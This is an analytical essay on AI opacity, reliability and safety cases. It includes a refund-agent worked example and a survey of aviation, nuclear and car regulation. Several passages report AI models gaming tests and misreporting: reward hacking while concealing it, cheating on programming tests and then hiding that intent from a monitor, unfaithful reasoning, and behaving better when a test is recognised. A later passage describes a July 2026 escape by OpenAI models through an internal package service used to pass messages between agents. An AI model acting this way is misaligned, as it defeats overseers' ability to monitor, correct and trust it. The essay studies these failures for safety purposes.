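Durán and Pozzi discuss two weaknesses in their own account. First, an algorithm counts as reliable if it produces sound results more often than not, so a cancer detection program can still count as reliable after telling a sick patient that she is healthy. Second, scientists rarely have every kind of evidence, so they can give too much weight to the few kinds they have.

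*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises the further problem that reliability depends on which group of cases is considered. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease correctly in 95% of patients and a doctor in 92%, but among patients under 30 the program is right 80% of the time and the doctor 90%. If they disagree about a 25-year-old woman, the overall figures favour the program and the figures for her age group favour the doctor. The narrower group is the better guide if the sample is large enough. But she belongs to many other groups, and most will be too small to have reliable figures. Someone who understood how the program works might know which of her characteristics mattered.

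Reliabilism refutes the blanket claim that nobody can be justified in relying on what they don't understand. It doesn't answer Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, because they would accept an opaque system with a proven failure rate of one per billion hours but argue that nobody can prove such a rate.

It also leaves out people who want an explanation for reasons other than accuracy. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that ordinary people cannot be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, and that public bodies may conflict with democratic values when they use opaque models. A woman who loses a benefit needs to know the grounds for the decision in order to contest it, and a 99% accuracy rate doesn't help her argue that her case is one of the errors.

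### Explanations made afterwards, and simple models

Many programs now offer such grounds. Durán and Pozzi describe QII, which measures how much each input influences a result. In their example, a network classifies Mr X as having a low income. He is 23, was born in Vietnam, left school after the eleventh grade, has never married and has made $14,000 in capital gains. The result is odd, because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The QII report shows that his marital status, relationships and education had the most influence, although a reader might have suspected that the network was penalising his origin.

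Durán and Pozzi object that nobody knows whether the explaining program is itself correct or impartial. A bank might choose one that makes the bank look good. Checking it with a second explaining program raises the same question about the second, and so on. But an auditor can avoid this regress by testing the explanation directly on the network. The auditor can change Mr X's marital status to "married", run the network again and see whether the classification changes.

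Their other objection is that an explanation can be accurate while the output is nonsense. They discuss a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Someone could show exactly which facial features the network relied on without learning anything about crime. This is true, but the case also gives a reason to want explanations. Critics of the study noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, and the criminals were not. People would have suspected this much sooner from an explanation that pointed to the corners of the mouth than from the accuracy figure.

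The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in 2019. If an explanation matched a model's behaviour in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

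Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand in the first place. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that predicted about as well on data from Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest.

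Anyone can apply these rules and dispute them. But they are right only about two-thirds of the time, so a transparent model can still be too unreliable to justify jailing someone. The inputs in this example, such as age and number of offences, are also already meaningful. Rudin argued that in such fields there is often no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and the evidence supports her. Her argument does not extend to tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, where the inputs are pixel values that mean little individually.

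### Are people held to the same standard?

The parody of Bailey's essay suggested that critics hold AI to a standard that humans fail, and psychologists have good evidence that humans do fail it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. The driver in Bailey's example, who explains afterwards why she swerved, may be similarly mistaken about her reasons.

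The charge is strongest when a program would replace a person. If a hospital lets a radiologist work without explaining how she recognises a tumour, it needs a special reason to require an explanation of how software with a lower error rate does so.

One such reason is that people's mistakes are more varied. A radiologist who overlooks a certain kind of tumour affects only her own patients, and colleagues may catch the error. A program with the same weakness makes the same error in every hospital that installs it, which is known as a common-cause failure. We also have much more experience of how tired, distracted or drunk people go wrong than of how a new network does.

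The charge of a double standard mostly doesn't apply to aircraft and nuclear plants. A network in a flight control system would replace conventional software, and engineers already insist on understanding that software's design. Bloomfield and Rushby hold the network to no higher standard than the software.

### Tracing a network's calculations

The obvious way to meet their demand would be to make large networks understandable. Researchers have made real progress, but far less than a safety case for an aircraft would need.

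A single node often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot understand a network by inspecting its nodes one by one. The usual solution is to train a second network that represents the first one's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *grab it*".

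In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to trace how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, and then features that led to "Austin". To check that the model really got its answer this way, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This experiment on the network's internals is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of them would be.

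They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school of carrying the 1. Like the shoppers' reasons, this explanation was plausible but did not describe what had happened.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that these traces gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result.

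Other groups found problems with the features themselves. Also in March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful requests. A much simpler method, which fits one straight-line formula to the network's raw activity, did better, and the team shifted its work away from such features. Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol applied the technique to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. By a standard automated score, the features looked about as meaningful as those from trained networks. A feature that seems to make sense is therefore weak evidence until somebody changes it and observes the effect, as Anthropic's team did with Texas.

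OpenAI has tried making the network simpler, applying Rudin's approach to language models. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues described small models they had trained with almost all their weights set to zero. The parts that handled a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Some were small enough for a person to follow completely. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones with the same ability.

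### Auditing a model with a planted fault

These tools help in practice only if people can use them to find a model's faults. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit quirks in the program that scored its answers during training, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also learned not to admit this. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told what to look for.

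Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. Access clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the quirks.

Researchers can also use a model's internal features to detect that a test is misleading. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers suppressed the features associated with recognising a test, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. A failure rate measured without that step would have been too low. Interpretability improved the estimate of reliability but didn't explain the misbehaviour.

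### Whether written reasoning can be believed

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes them less opaque only if the text reflects the calculation that produced the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, models learned during training to earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They exploited it on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

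Written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the team then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor lost most of its value.

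These results are consistent with each other if models tend to write out a plan when a task is too hard to do without one, such as cheating on a long programming task, which takes several steps, and often leave out influences that need no planning, such as a hint. Even honest reasoning can mislead a monitor if the model starts from a false belief, as in the Mythos 5 case.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

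All these audits and traces found something, such as a hidden objective or an unmentioned hint. To use Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, an engineer needs a finding that the system contains no dangerous fault. A search that finds nothing supports this only if it would probably have found such a fault had one existed.

Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a certain kind of fault. Their audit detects such faults 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the fault is there falls to

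(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.2

So a clean audit raises their confidence from 50% to 80%. To reach 95%, they would need an audit that catches about 95% of these faults, and nobody has measured a detection rate that precisely. Three successes in four attempts on one planted fault are weak evidence of how often audits would catch faults that arise by accident. The calculation also covers only the kind of fault the auditors looked for.

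Researchers have done better with very small networks. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 networks built like language models, each trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They worked out how the networks did it and used this to prove minimum levels of accuracy over all possible inputs. The better they understood a network, the shorter the proof could be. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument requires this kind of result, because it limits how often the network can fail in any way, including ways nobody has thought of.

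The difficulty was that each part of the network without a neat explanation contributed a small error. A proof has to assume that the errors could add up in the worst possible way, which weakens the guarantee. The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku left much of the computation unexplained, and a dangerous fault could be there as easily as anywhere else. An engineer can repair the faults that interpretability reveals in such a model, but for a guarantee about the rest she still needs a guard or a use that tolerates some failures.

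## How a safety case keeps the four claims apart

A safety case is the argument a developer makes to someone else, such as a regulator or her employer, that an AI system is safe enough for the use she has chosen. To write one, she has to state exactly what she is promising, and a promise to limit losses needs different evidence from a promise that the system will make few mistakes.

### Claims, argument, evidence and doubts

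A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot never leaves its cage". Evidence is anything that bears on a claim, such as a test result or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Most important claims are too broad to check directly, so the writer of a safety case uses the argument to divide them into smaller claims, and divides those again, until someone can check each one.

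Engineers at the University of York have adapted safety cases to machine learning in a method called AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a diagram in which claims appear as goals, evidence as solutions, and separate boxes record the context and assumptions on which a claim depends.

AMLAS sets out six stages and illustrates them with the part of a self-driving car that reads road signs. The team works out what the whole car needs from the sign reader, then turns those needs into requirements for the network. The team checks the data, the training, and the network's performance on pictures the network hasn't processed before. Finally, it checks that the network still meets the car's needs once it is running in the car. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

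Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from claims about reliability or performance, because safety depends on where and how people use the system. Two sign-reading systems might each misread one speed limit in 1,000, but one that reads 60 as 30 usually just makes the car late, while one that reads 30 as 60 may send it through a village at twice the limit.

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks such as image classifiers, not language models. A firm that rents a language model would have trouble with the stages on data and training, because it usually has access to neither. It could still work through the stages on requirements, testing and deployment.

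The other tradition, Assurance 2.0, began with a 2020 manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It focuses on whether each step of the argument is sound, and allows only five kinds of step. A step can make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, replace one claim with another that supports it, calculate one value from others, or connect a claim to evidence. Whoever makes the argument also has to justify each step, for example by showing that the parts of a divided claim cover the whole.

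Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. They should search for defeaters until they are confident that no new discovery would change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked example. One defeater was that no evidence showed two claims to be equivalent, so the step that replaced one with the other was withdrawn. Another is that two claims rest on the same indirect test, so a flaw in that test would weaken both, a common-cause failure in the evidence rather than the machine.

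### Four claims about one refund agent

Suppose a company that sells extras for phone games uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. Most are for items that cost about a dollar. The agent grants around 3,000 requests a day and makes the wrong decision on 2% of all requests, or 200 a day. The payment system rejects any refund above $50 and cuts the agent off before the day's total can pass $5,000. If that happens, staff handle the remaining requests.

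"The agent is safe to use" is too vague to check. A precise version might be that the agent's mistakes will cost no more than the company has agreed to accept, and that engineers can investigate them. The company divides this into four claims:

- Engineers can replay any run from the past 90 days.
- The agent cannot refund more than $5,000 in a calendar day.
- The agent decides fewer than 2.5% of requests wrongly.
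- Engineers can find the cause of at least 70% of its errors.

These claims correspond to randomness, unpredictability, unreliability and opacity, but they don't cover everything that could go wrong. For example, the agent reads customers' orders, so it might send one customer another's address. The company needs a fifth claim, that the agent can open only the records of the customer it is dealing with. Under Assurance 2.0, someone has to show that the four claims cover the whole, and they should notice this gap when they try.

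**Replay.** The company keeps a full log of each run, including its seed, and uses batch-invariant software. Engineers replay 1,000 randomly chosen old runs, and every one matches. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of runs would fail to replay. The safety case must also record the assumption that the provider will keep the same model version available for 90 days. Replay doesn't prevent any of the 200 daily errors, but it lets engineers reproduce them.

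**The cap.** Engineers can read the few lines of payment-system code that enforce the limit, test them with refunds of $50.00 and $50.01, and confirm that the agent's account cannot change them. An agent that granted every request at $50 would pay out $500,000 a day without the cut-off, but can pay out only $5,000 with it. This argument does not depend on the 2% error rate, the replay log or any explanation of the model, so the cap holds even if the other three claims are false.

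The cut-off has to work, however, and engineers should record their doubts about it. The payment system might check two $50 refunds at the same instant, find a total of $4,940 both times and approve both, which would take the total to $5,040. If it checked 200 at once, the total could reach $14,940. The check and the payment must therefore happen as a single step. The company also cannot assume that a broken cut-off and an attack are unlikely to coincide, because a fraudster who discovers the fault will exploit it.

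Other doubts concern what the claim leaves out. The agent might also be able to send gift vouchers, which the limit on refunds doesn't cover. If it paid $1,900 in wrong refunds and $3,000 in correct ones every day, it would never reach the $5,000 cut-off, but the wrong refunds would cost about $690,000 a year. A fraudster could also use up the $5,000 early in the day, leaving staff to deal with all the other customers.

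**The error rate.** Staff review 5,000 requests chosen at random from two weeks of traffic and find 100 wrong decisions. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then about 2.4%, which supports the claim. Ten errors in 500 requests would give the same 2% average, but the upper bound would be 3.4%, too high to support the claim.

A second check that halved the error rate would cut wrong decisions from 200 a day to 100. On an ordinary day this matters more than the cap. Suppose half of the 200 errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong refunds of about a dollar each. The wrong refunds cost about $100 a day, far below the cap, and the cap doesn't help customers who were wrongly refused. But the error rate applies only to the usual mix of requests, while the cap applies to any mix, including one designed by fraudsters.

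To find out why the agent makes mistakes, engineers propose a cause for each of the 100 errors from the review, change only that cause, and run the case again. For example, the refund policy might give 14 days in one paragraph and 30 in another, and the agent might decide correctly once someone removes the contradiction. One corrected answer isn't enough to confirm the cause, because almost any rewording might change a close decision. The change should also correct similar errors without making correct decisions wrong.

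If the engineers confirm a cause for 80 of the 100 errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that they can find the cause of at least 70% of errors. They may manage this without understanding the network, since many causes will be in documents and databases. Interpretability might help with the other 20. The claim about finding causes depends partly on the replay claim, because a proposed cause is hard to test if the agent's answers change anyway.

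The following table shows the effect of adding each remedy on its own, with the $50 limit always in place.

| Remedy | Runs engineers can replay | Most the agent can refund in a day | Wrong decisions a day | Errors with a known cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, logs and batch-invariant software | Nearly all | $500,000 | 200 | No change, though causes are easier to test |
| Daily cut-off | No change | $5,000 | 200 | No change |
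| Second check that halves the error rate | No change | $500,000 | 100 | No change |
| Investigation of causes | No change | $500,000 | 200, until someone fixes a cause | More |

### Remedies that miss the complaint

Once the claims are separate, it is easier to notice when somebody answers a complaint about one property with a remedy for another.

| Complaint about the agent | Remedy offered | Why it misses | What would help |
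|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses honest customers | A fixed seed | A customer who sends the same request again gets the same refusal | A lower error rate, or staff who review refusals |
| A fraudster could talk it into paying out a fortune | An explanation of every refund | The money has gone before anyone reads the explanation | A limit in the payment system |
| Identical requests get different answers | A higher accuracy score | The average can rise while runs still disagree | Seeds and batch-invariant software |
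| Nobody can tell a customer why it refused her | A daily spending limit | The limit restricts payments and gives no reasons | A confirmed cause, or a decision based on a published rule |
| It misreads the same clause of the policy every time | A vote among repeated runs | Every run makes the same mistake | A clearer clause, or a different kind of check |
| Nobody knows what it will do with a new kind of request | A month without complaints | No such request arrived that month | Limits that apply to every request |

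Some of these remedies help indirectly. A developer can cite a fixed seed to support the claim about causes, as long as she doesn't also count it as evidence of a lower error rate.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who says the company can't rely on the $5,000 limit because nobody understands the model has given no reason to doubt the limit. She would do better to ask whether the limit holds for vouchers, or for refunds that arrive at the same instant.

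### Guards around the model or confidence in it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two views of how to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. On the dependability view, the developer relies on the model as little as possible and trusts guards around it instead. On the trustworthiness view, the developer seeks assurance of the model itself through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. Most real systems fall between the two, depending on how much the developer's argument relies on the model itself behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end of this range and invite others to argue for the other end.

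A strong argument for the dependability view is that its evidence remains valid when the model changes. When the games company installs a new model, it has to measure the error rate again, but the evidence for the cap still holds because the payment system hasn't changed. Engineers also have experience with this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to methods developed years ago for using commercial software in critical systems when engineers didn't know how carefully it had been written.

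Someone who takes this view has to address unpredictability by showing that the guard covers every output the model could produce. She also has to show that the guard itself is reliable, but she can largely ignore the model's randomness and opacity.

But a guard needs an exact definition of what it must prevent. The company can define a refund above $50, but a guard that could tell right refusals from wrong ones would be doing the agent's job. The same is true of a guard against tactless or misleading advice. This is the best argument for the trustworthiness view, because many of the things people want from an AI system are matters of judgement, and no simple limit will correct a model's poor judgement.

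On this view, the developer must address unreliability first, including on unfamiliar inputs. For uses that can tolerate almost no failures, she must also address opacity, because testing alone is not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that proponents of this view often don't assess realistically how much harm a failure could do or how much confidence is needed. They welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but say that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. A developer who shows that new training halved the number of bad answers has improved the model but hasn't justified such a claim.

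The games company can take the dependability view of its money, where a fixed limit works, and the trustworthiness view of its decisions, where a 2.5% error rate is tolerable and easy to test.

A safety case still has to check how the parts behave together. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that all work as specified. Suppose the agent grants a refund and tells the customer that her money is on its way, but the payment system then rejects the payment because the daily limit has been reached. The agent made the right decision and the cut-off worked, but the customer has received a false promise.

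### Safety cases for the most capable models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, have begun to borrow the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case covers deployment "in a given context". Unlike the refund agent, which has one narrow context, a general-purpose model may have millions.

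OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the problem by stages and describes four kinds of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the protections OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage. The last column of this table relates those protections to the four properties.

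| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Property the argument mainly deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Unpredictability |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Unreliability |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Unreliability |

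During research, OpenAI takes something close to the dependability view. According to 日本時事新聞, the company thinks developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once employees start using the model. A claim that a model is aligned is largely a claim about reliability, where a failure means the model acts against its developers' intentions.

The argument covers opacity through monitoring. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and counts a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't. This part of the argument depends on the quality of the written reasoning. Randomness plays little part, although one test recreates past sessions of the company's coding agent, Codex, to see how a new model tends to behave.

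Some of OpenAI's claims are as easy to check as the refund limit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which anyone with access could test with a stopwatch. The article also reports that the output stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. On 20 September, a research agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A safety case that relied on a quick halt would need separate claims about how fast the company detects a problem and how fast it decides to act.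 OpenAI now pauses a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

The escape in July 2026 shows why it is important to look for routes that nobody has listed. OpenAI's models got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The service was in practice part of the boundary, much as gift vouchers would be part of the refund agent's spending.

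OpenAI does not yet claim to have safety cases of the kind used in older industries. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

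Developers have also used inability arguments, which hold that a model isn't capable of causing a certain harm. These depend on tests that would reveal the capability if the model had it. A control argument holds that the safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* bases its worked example on a Google DeepMind case that relied on inability, but adds oversight and other controls. Many of the doubts recorded in the example would defeat an inability argument on its own, but they matter less with these controls in place. This moves the example towards the dependability view, and the developers then have to defend the controls.

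Some people want governments to require this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation that include risk assessments, testing and auditing.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes a system in which a company must stop only when auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a case about deployment doesn't protect against someone stealing a company's methods and building a dangerous model.

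Westover's objection is strongest against claims about a model's own behaviour, where a developer would have to show that dangerous actions are extremely rare. It is weaker against a claim that a halt order works in 35 seconds, but that claim alone isn't enough to show that a frontier model is safe. He would rather begin with rules that don't depend on judging each model, such as a ban on using models for AI research until they are six months old. Like the refund cut-off, this ban would apply however the model behaved, but it would restrict only that use.

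## What is at issue when machine learning enters critical systems

Aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, medicines and weapons all had safety rules before machine learning was introduced. In disputes over how those rules should apply to machine learning, critics often name one of the four properties when their evidence concerns another.

How much unreliability people accept also varies by field. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The report notes that people would tolerate a different risk from the same aircraft in military service.

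### Aircraft and the demand for determinism

A common objection in aviation is that certification requires determinism and machine learning lacks it. *UAM Testing*, a page from AFuzion, which publishes tutorials on avionics standards, describes neural networks whose responses keep evolving as they learn. It contrasts them with safety-critical systems, whose developers must prove that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* reports that a panel of aviation experts listed "All AI is non-deterministic" as a myth. The panel's moderator worked for Daedalean, a company developing AI to fly aircraft.

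The two sides are partly talking about different things. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, people sometimes use "deterministic" to mean conventional, rule-based software, as opposed to machine learning. In the strict sense, a frozen network on suitable hardware can be deterministic too, as Forsberg and colleagues said. AFuzion's objection is sound for a network that keeps learning in flight, but the first certification projects all use frozen networks.

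*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) identifies two requirements in the standards that machine learning has trouble meeting: tracing the design to detailed requirements, and measuring how much of the software the tests have exercised. If no test runs a particular line of landing-gear software, for example, somebody has to explain why the line is there, and may discover a function that nobody asked for.

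Neither requirements tracing nor test coverage works as a check on a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage without revealing anything.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a new standard for machine learning in aircraft, describe the gap in the same way. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, they say that existing methods rest on three assumptions, none of them about randomness: engineers work from requirements, produce designs that people can understand, and write code they can trace to a function.

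Regulators also mostly distinguish these terms. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, defines determinism, predictability and reliability separately, and gives a lack of information and excessive complexity as examples of what limits predictability. The FAA, the American regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed and deterministic once installed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI and treats learning AI as a research topic. But later in the roadmap, the FAA asks for testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI", and one of its research plans lists "algorithm determinism" beside explainability as a challenge in judging whether AI is trustworthy.

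Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are statistically consistent with the training data. They are right about randomness, provided the hardware is controlled, but their claim about predictability is too strong. Statistical consistency lets an engineer predict the network's average behaviour on familiar inputs, but not its output for a particular unfamiliar one. Bezzecchi and colleagues themselves list detecting unintended behaviour in unusual conditions as an unsolved problem.

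Repeatability also matters because engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small ones in the aircraft, which can change its outputs slightly. EASA therefore wants developers to show that the conversion hasn't made the network worse. If developers later change the aircraft's hardware, they have to work out which evidence still applies. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls it fundamental to know how this conversion affects accuracy.

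### What EASA and the FAA ask for

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of a broader concept paper, which EASA says adds guidance on reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

In a summary for a September conference of regulators, EASA (2026) said it looks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operating conditions, explanations suited to the people who need them, a workable role for humans, and attention to ethics. It also suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, such as how they chose their data and how they will notice if performance declines, but did not include whether the system is deterministic.

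One of EASA's more demanding objectives is a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation, one to help engineers justify the design and one to help pilots or controllers use the output. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

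The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace asked it to approve a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The two agreed on the evidence Collins would provide, including a description of the training data and test results. The project was a shrewd choice because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. Engineers can also use the old algorithm to work out the right answer for as many hypothetical flights as they like, whereas nobody has such an algorithm for recognising pedestrians.

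Both EASA and the draft standard limit how critical a machine-learning component may be. Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level E means a failure would have no effect on safety. The table shows how often guidance for large airliners allows each kind of failure to occur.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed frequency | Open to machine learning at first? |
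|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One per billion flight hours | No |
| B | Hazardous | One per 10 million | No |
| C | Major | One per 100,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | One per 1,000 | Yes |

The frequencies apply to failures of aircraft systems, and a software level is not itself a failure rate. Even so, testing stops being practical near the boundary between levels B and C. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for one year without a failure to support the figure for level C, and for a century to support the figure for level B.

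The objection is to randomness, but the evidence is about opacity, which makes it hard to prove a very low failure rate. Requiring determinism would exclude almost none of the networks that companies now propose, since they are already frozen. The cap on criticality fits the evidence much better, because it keeps networks out of the functions where nobody could yet justify relying on them. Regulators can raise the cap if better evidence appears.

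### Nuclear power

The nuclear debate started from opacity. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes the opacity of machine-learning systems as a significant challenge because it leaves "their biases unclear and their malfunctions mysterious". The study assumes that the systems stop learning before they are installed. It concludes that the regulator's principles are sound but that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation, including a clearer account of what "understanding" a system means.

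British nuclear regulation calls for two kinds of evidence about safety software. The developer must show that it specified, built and tested the software well, and an independent team must then examine and test the finished product. Opacity weakens the first kind of evidence, because good practice normally includes reviewing a design that people can follow. It weakens the second much less, because an independent team can test a neural network without understanding it.

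The industry had a similar argument over software that people could read. In the early 1990s, the builders of the Sizewell B power station wanted to claim that its computerised protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Critics doubted that anyone could demonstrate this for such a large program. The safety case eventually relied on a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes only a tenth as many failure-free tests to demonstrate, and on a simpler backup protection system that uses no software.

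Regulators have since taken a similar approach to AI. In September 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that tell developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be. A network that adjusts the plant during normal operation, with a conventional shutdown system as backup, needs far less evidence than one that decides when to shut the reactor down.

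Here the objection is about the right property, and the remedy works without anyone having to explain the network. It works less well where the network only gives advice. The 2021 study mentions AI that alerts operators when safety systems may be under stress. If operators come to rely on the alerts and stop checking the instruments, a missed alert causes harm that no shutdown system was designed to prevent. The plant then needs evidence of how often the network misses a problem.

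### Cars with long driving records

Mary Cummings, an engineer who has advised the American road-safety regulator, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that the failures of AI in self-driving cars are hard to predict. She gave the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. Other critics, such as Bailey, object that nobody can explain what the cars' software does.

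The National Academies committee puts more weight on error rates. It says that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, partly because training favours common cases over rare ones. They can also learn the wrong cue, as one network did when it told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A car should ideally not drive outside its approved conditions, but one that uses machine learning to recognise fog will sometimes fail to detect that it has left those conditions. Even within them, a car on public roads will meet objects that nobody has seen before.

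These are good reasons to expect failures, but only a driving record can show how many there are. The largest peer-reviewed comparison so far, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo. They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

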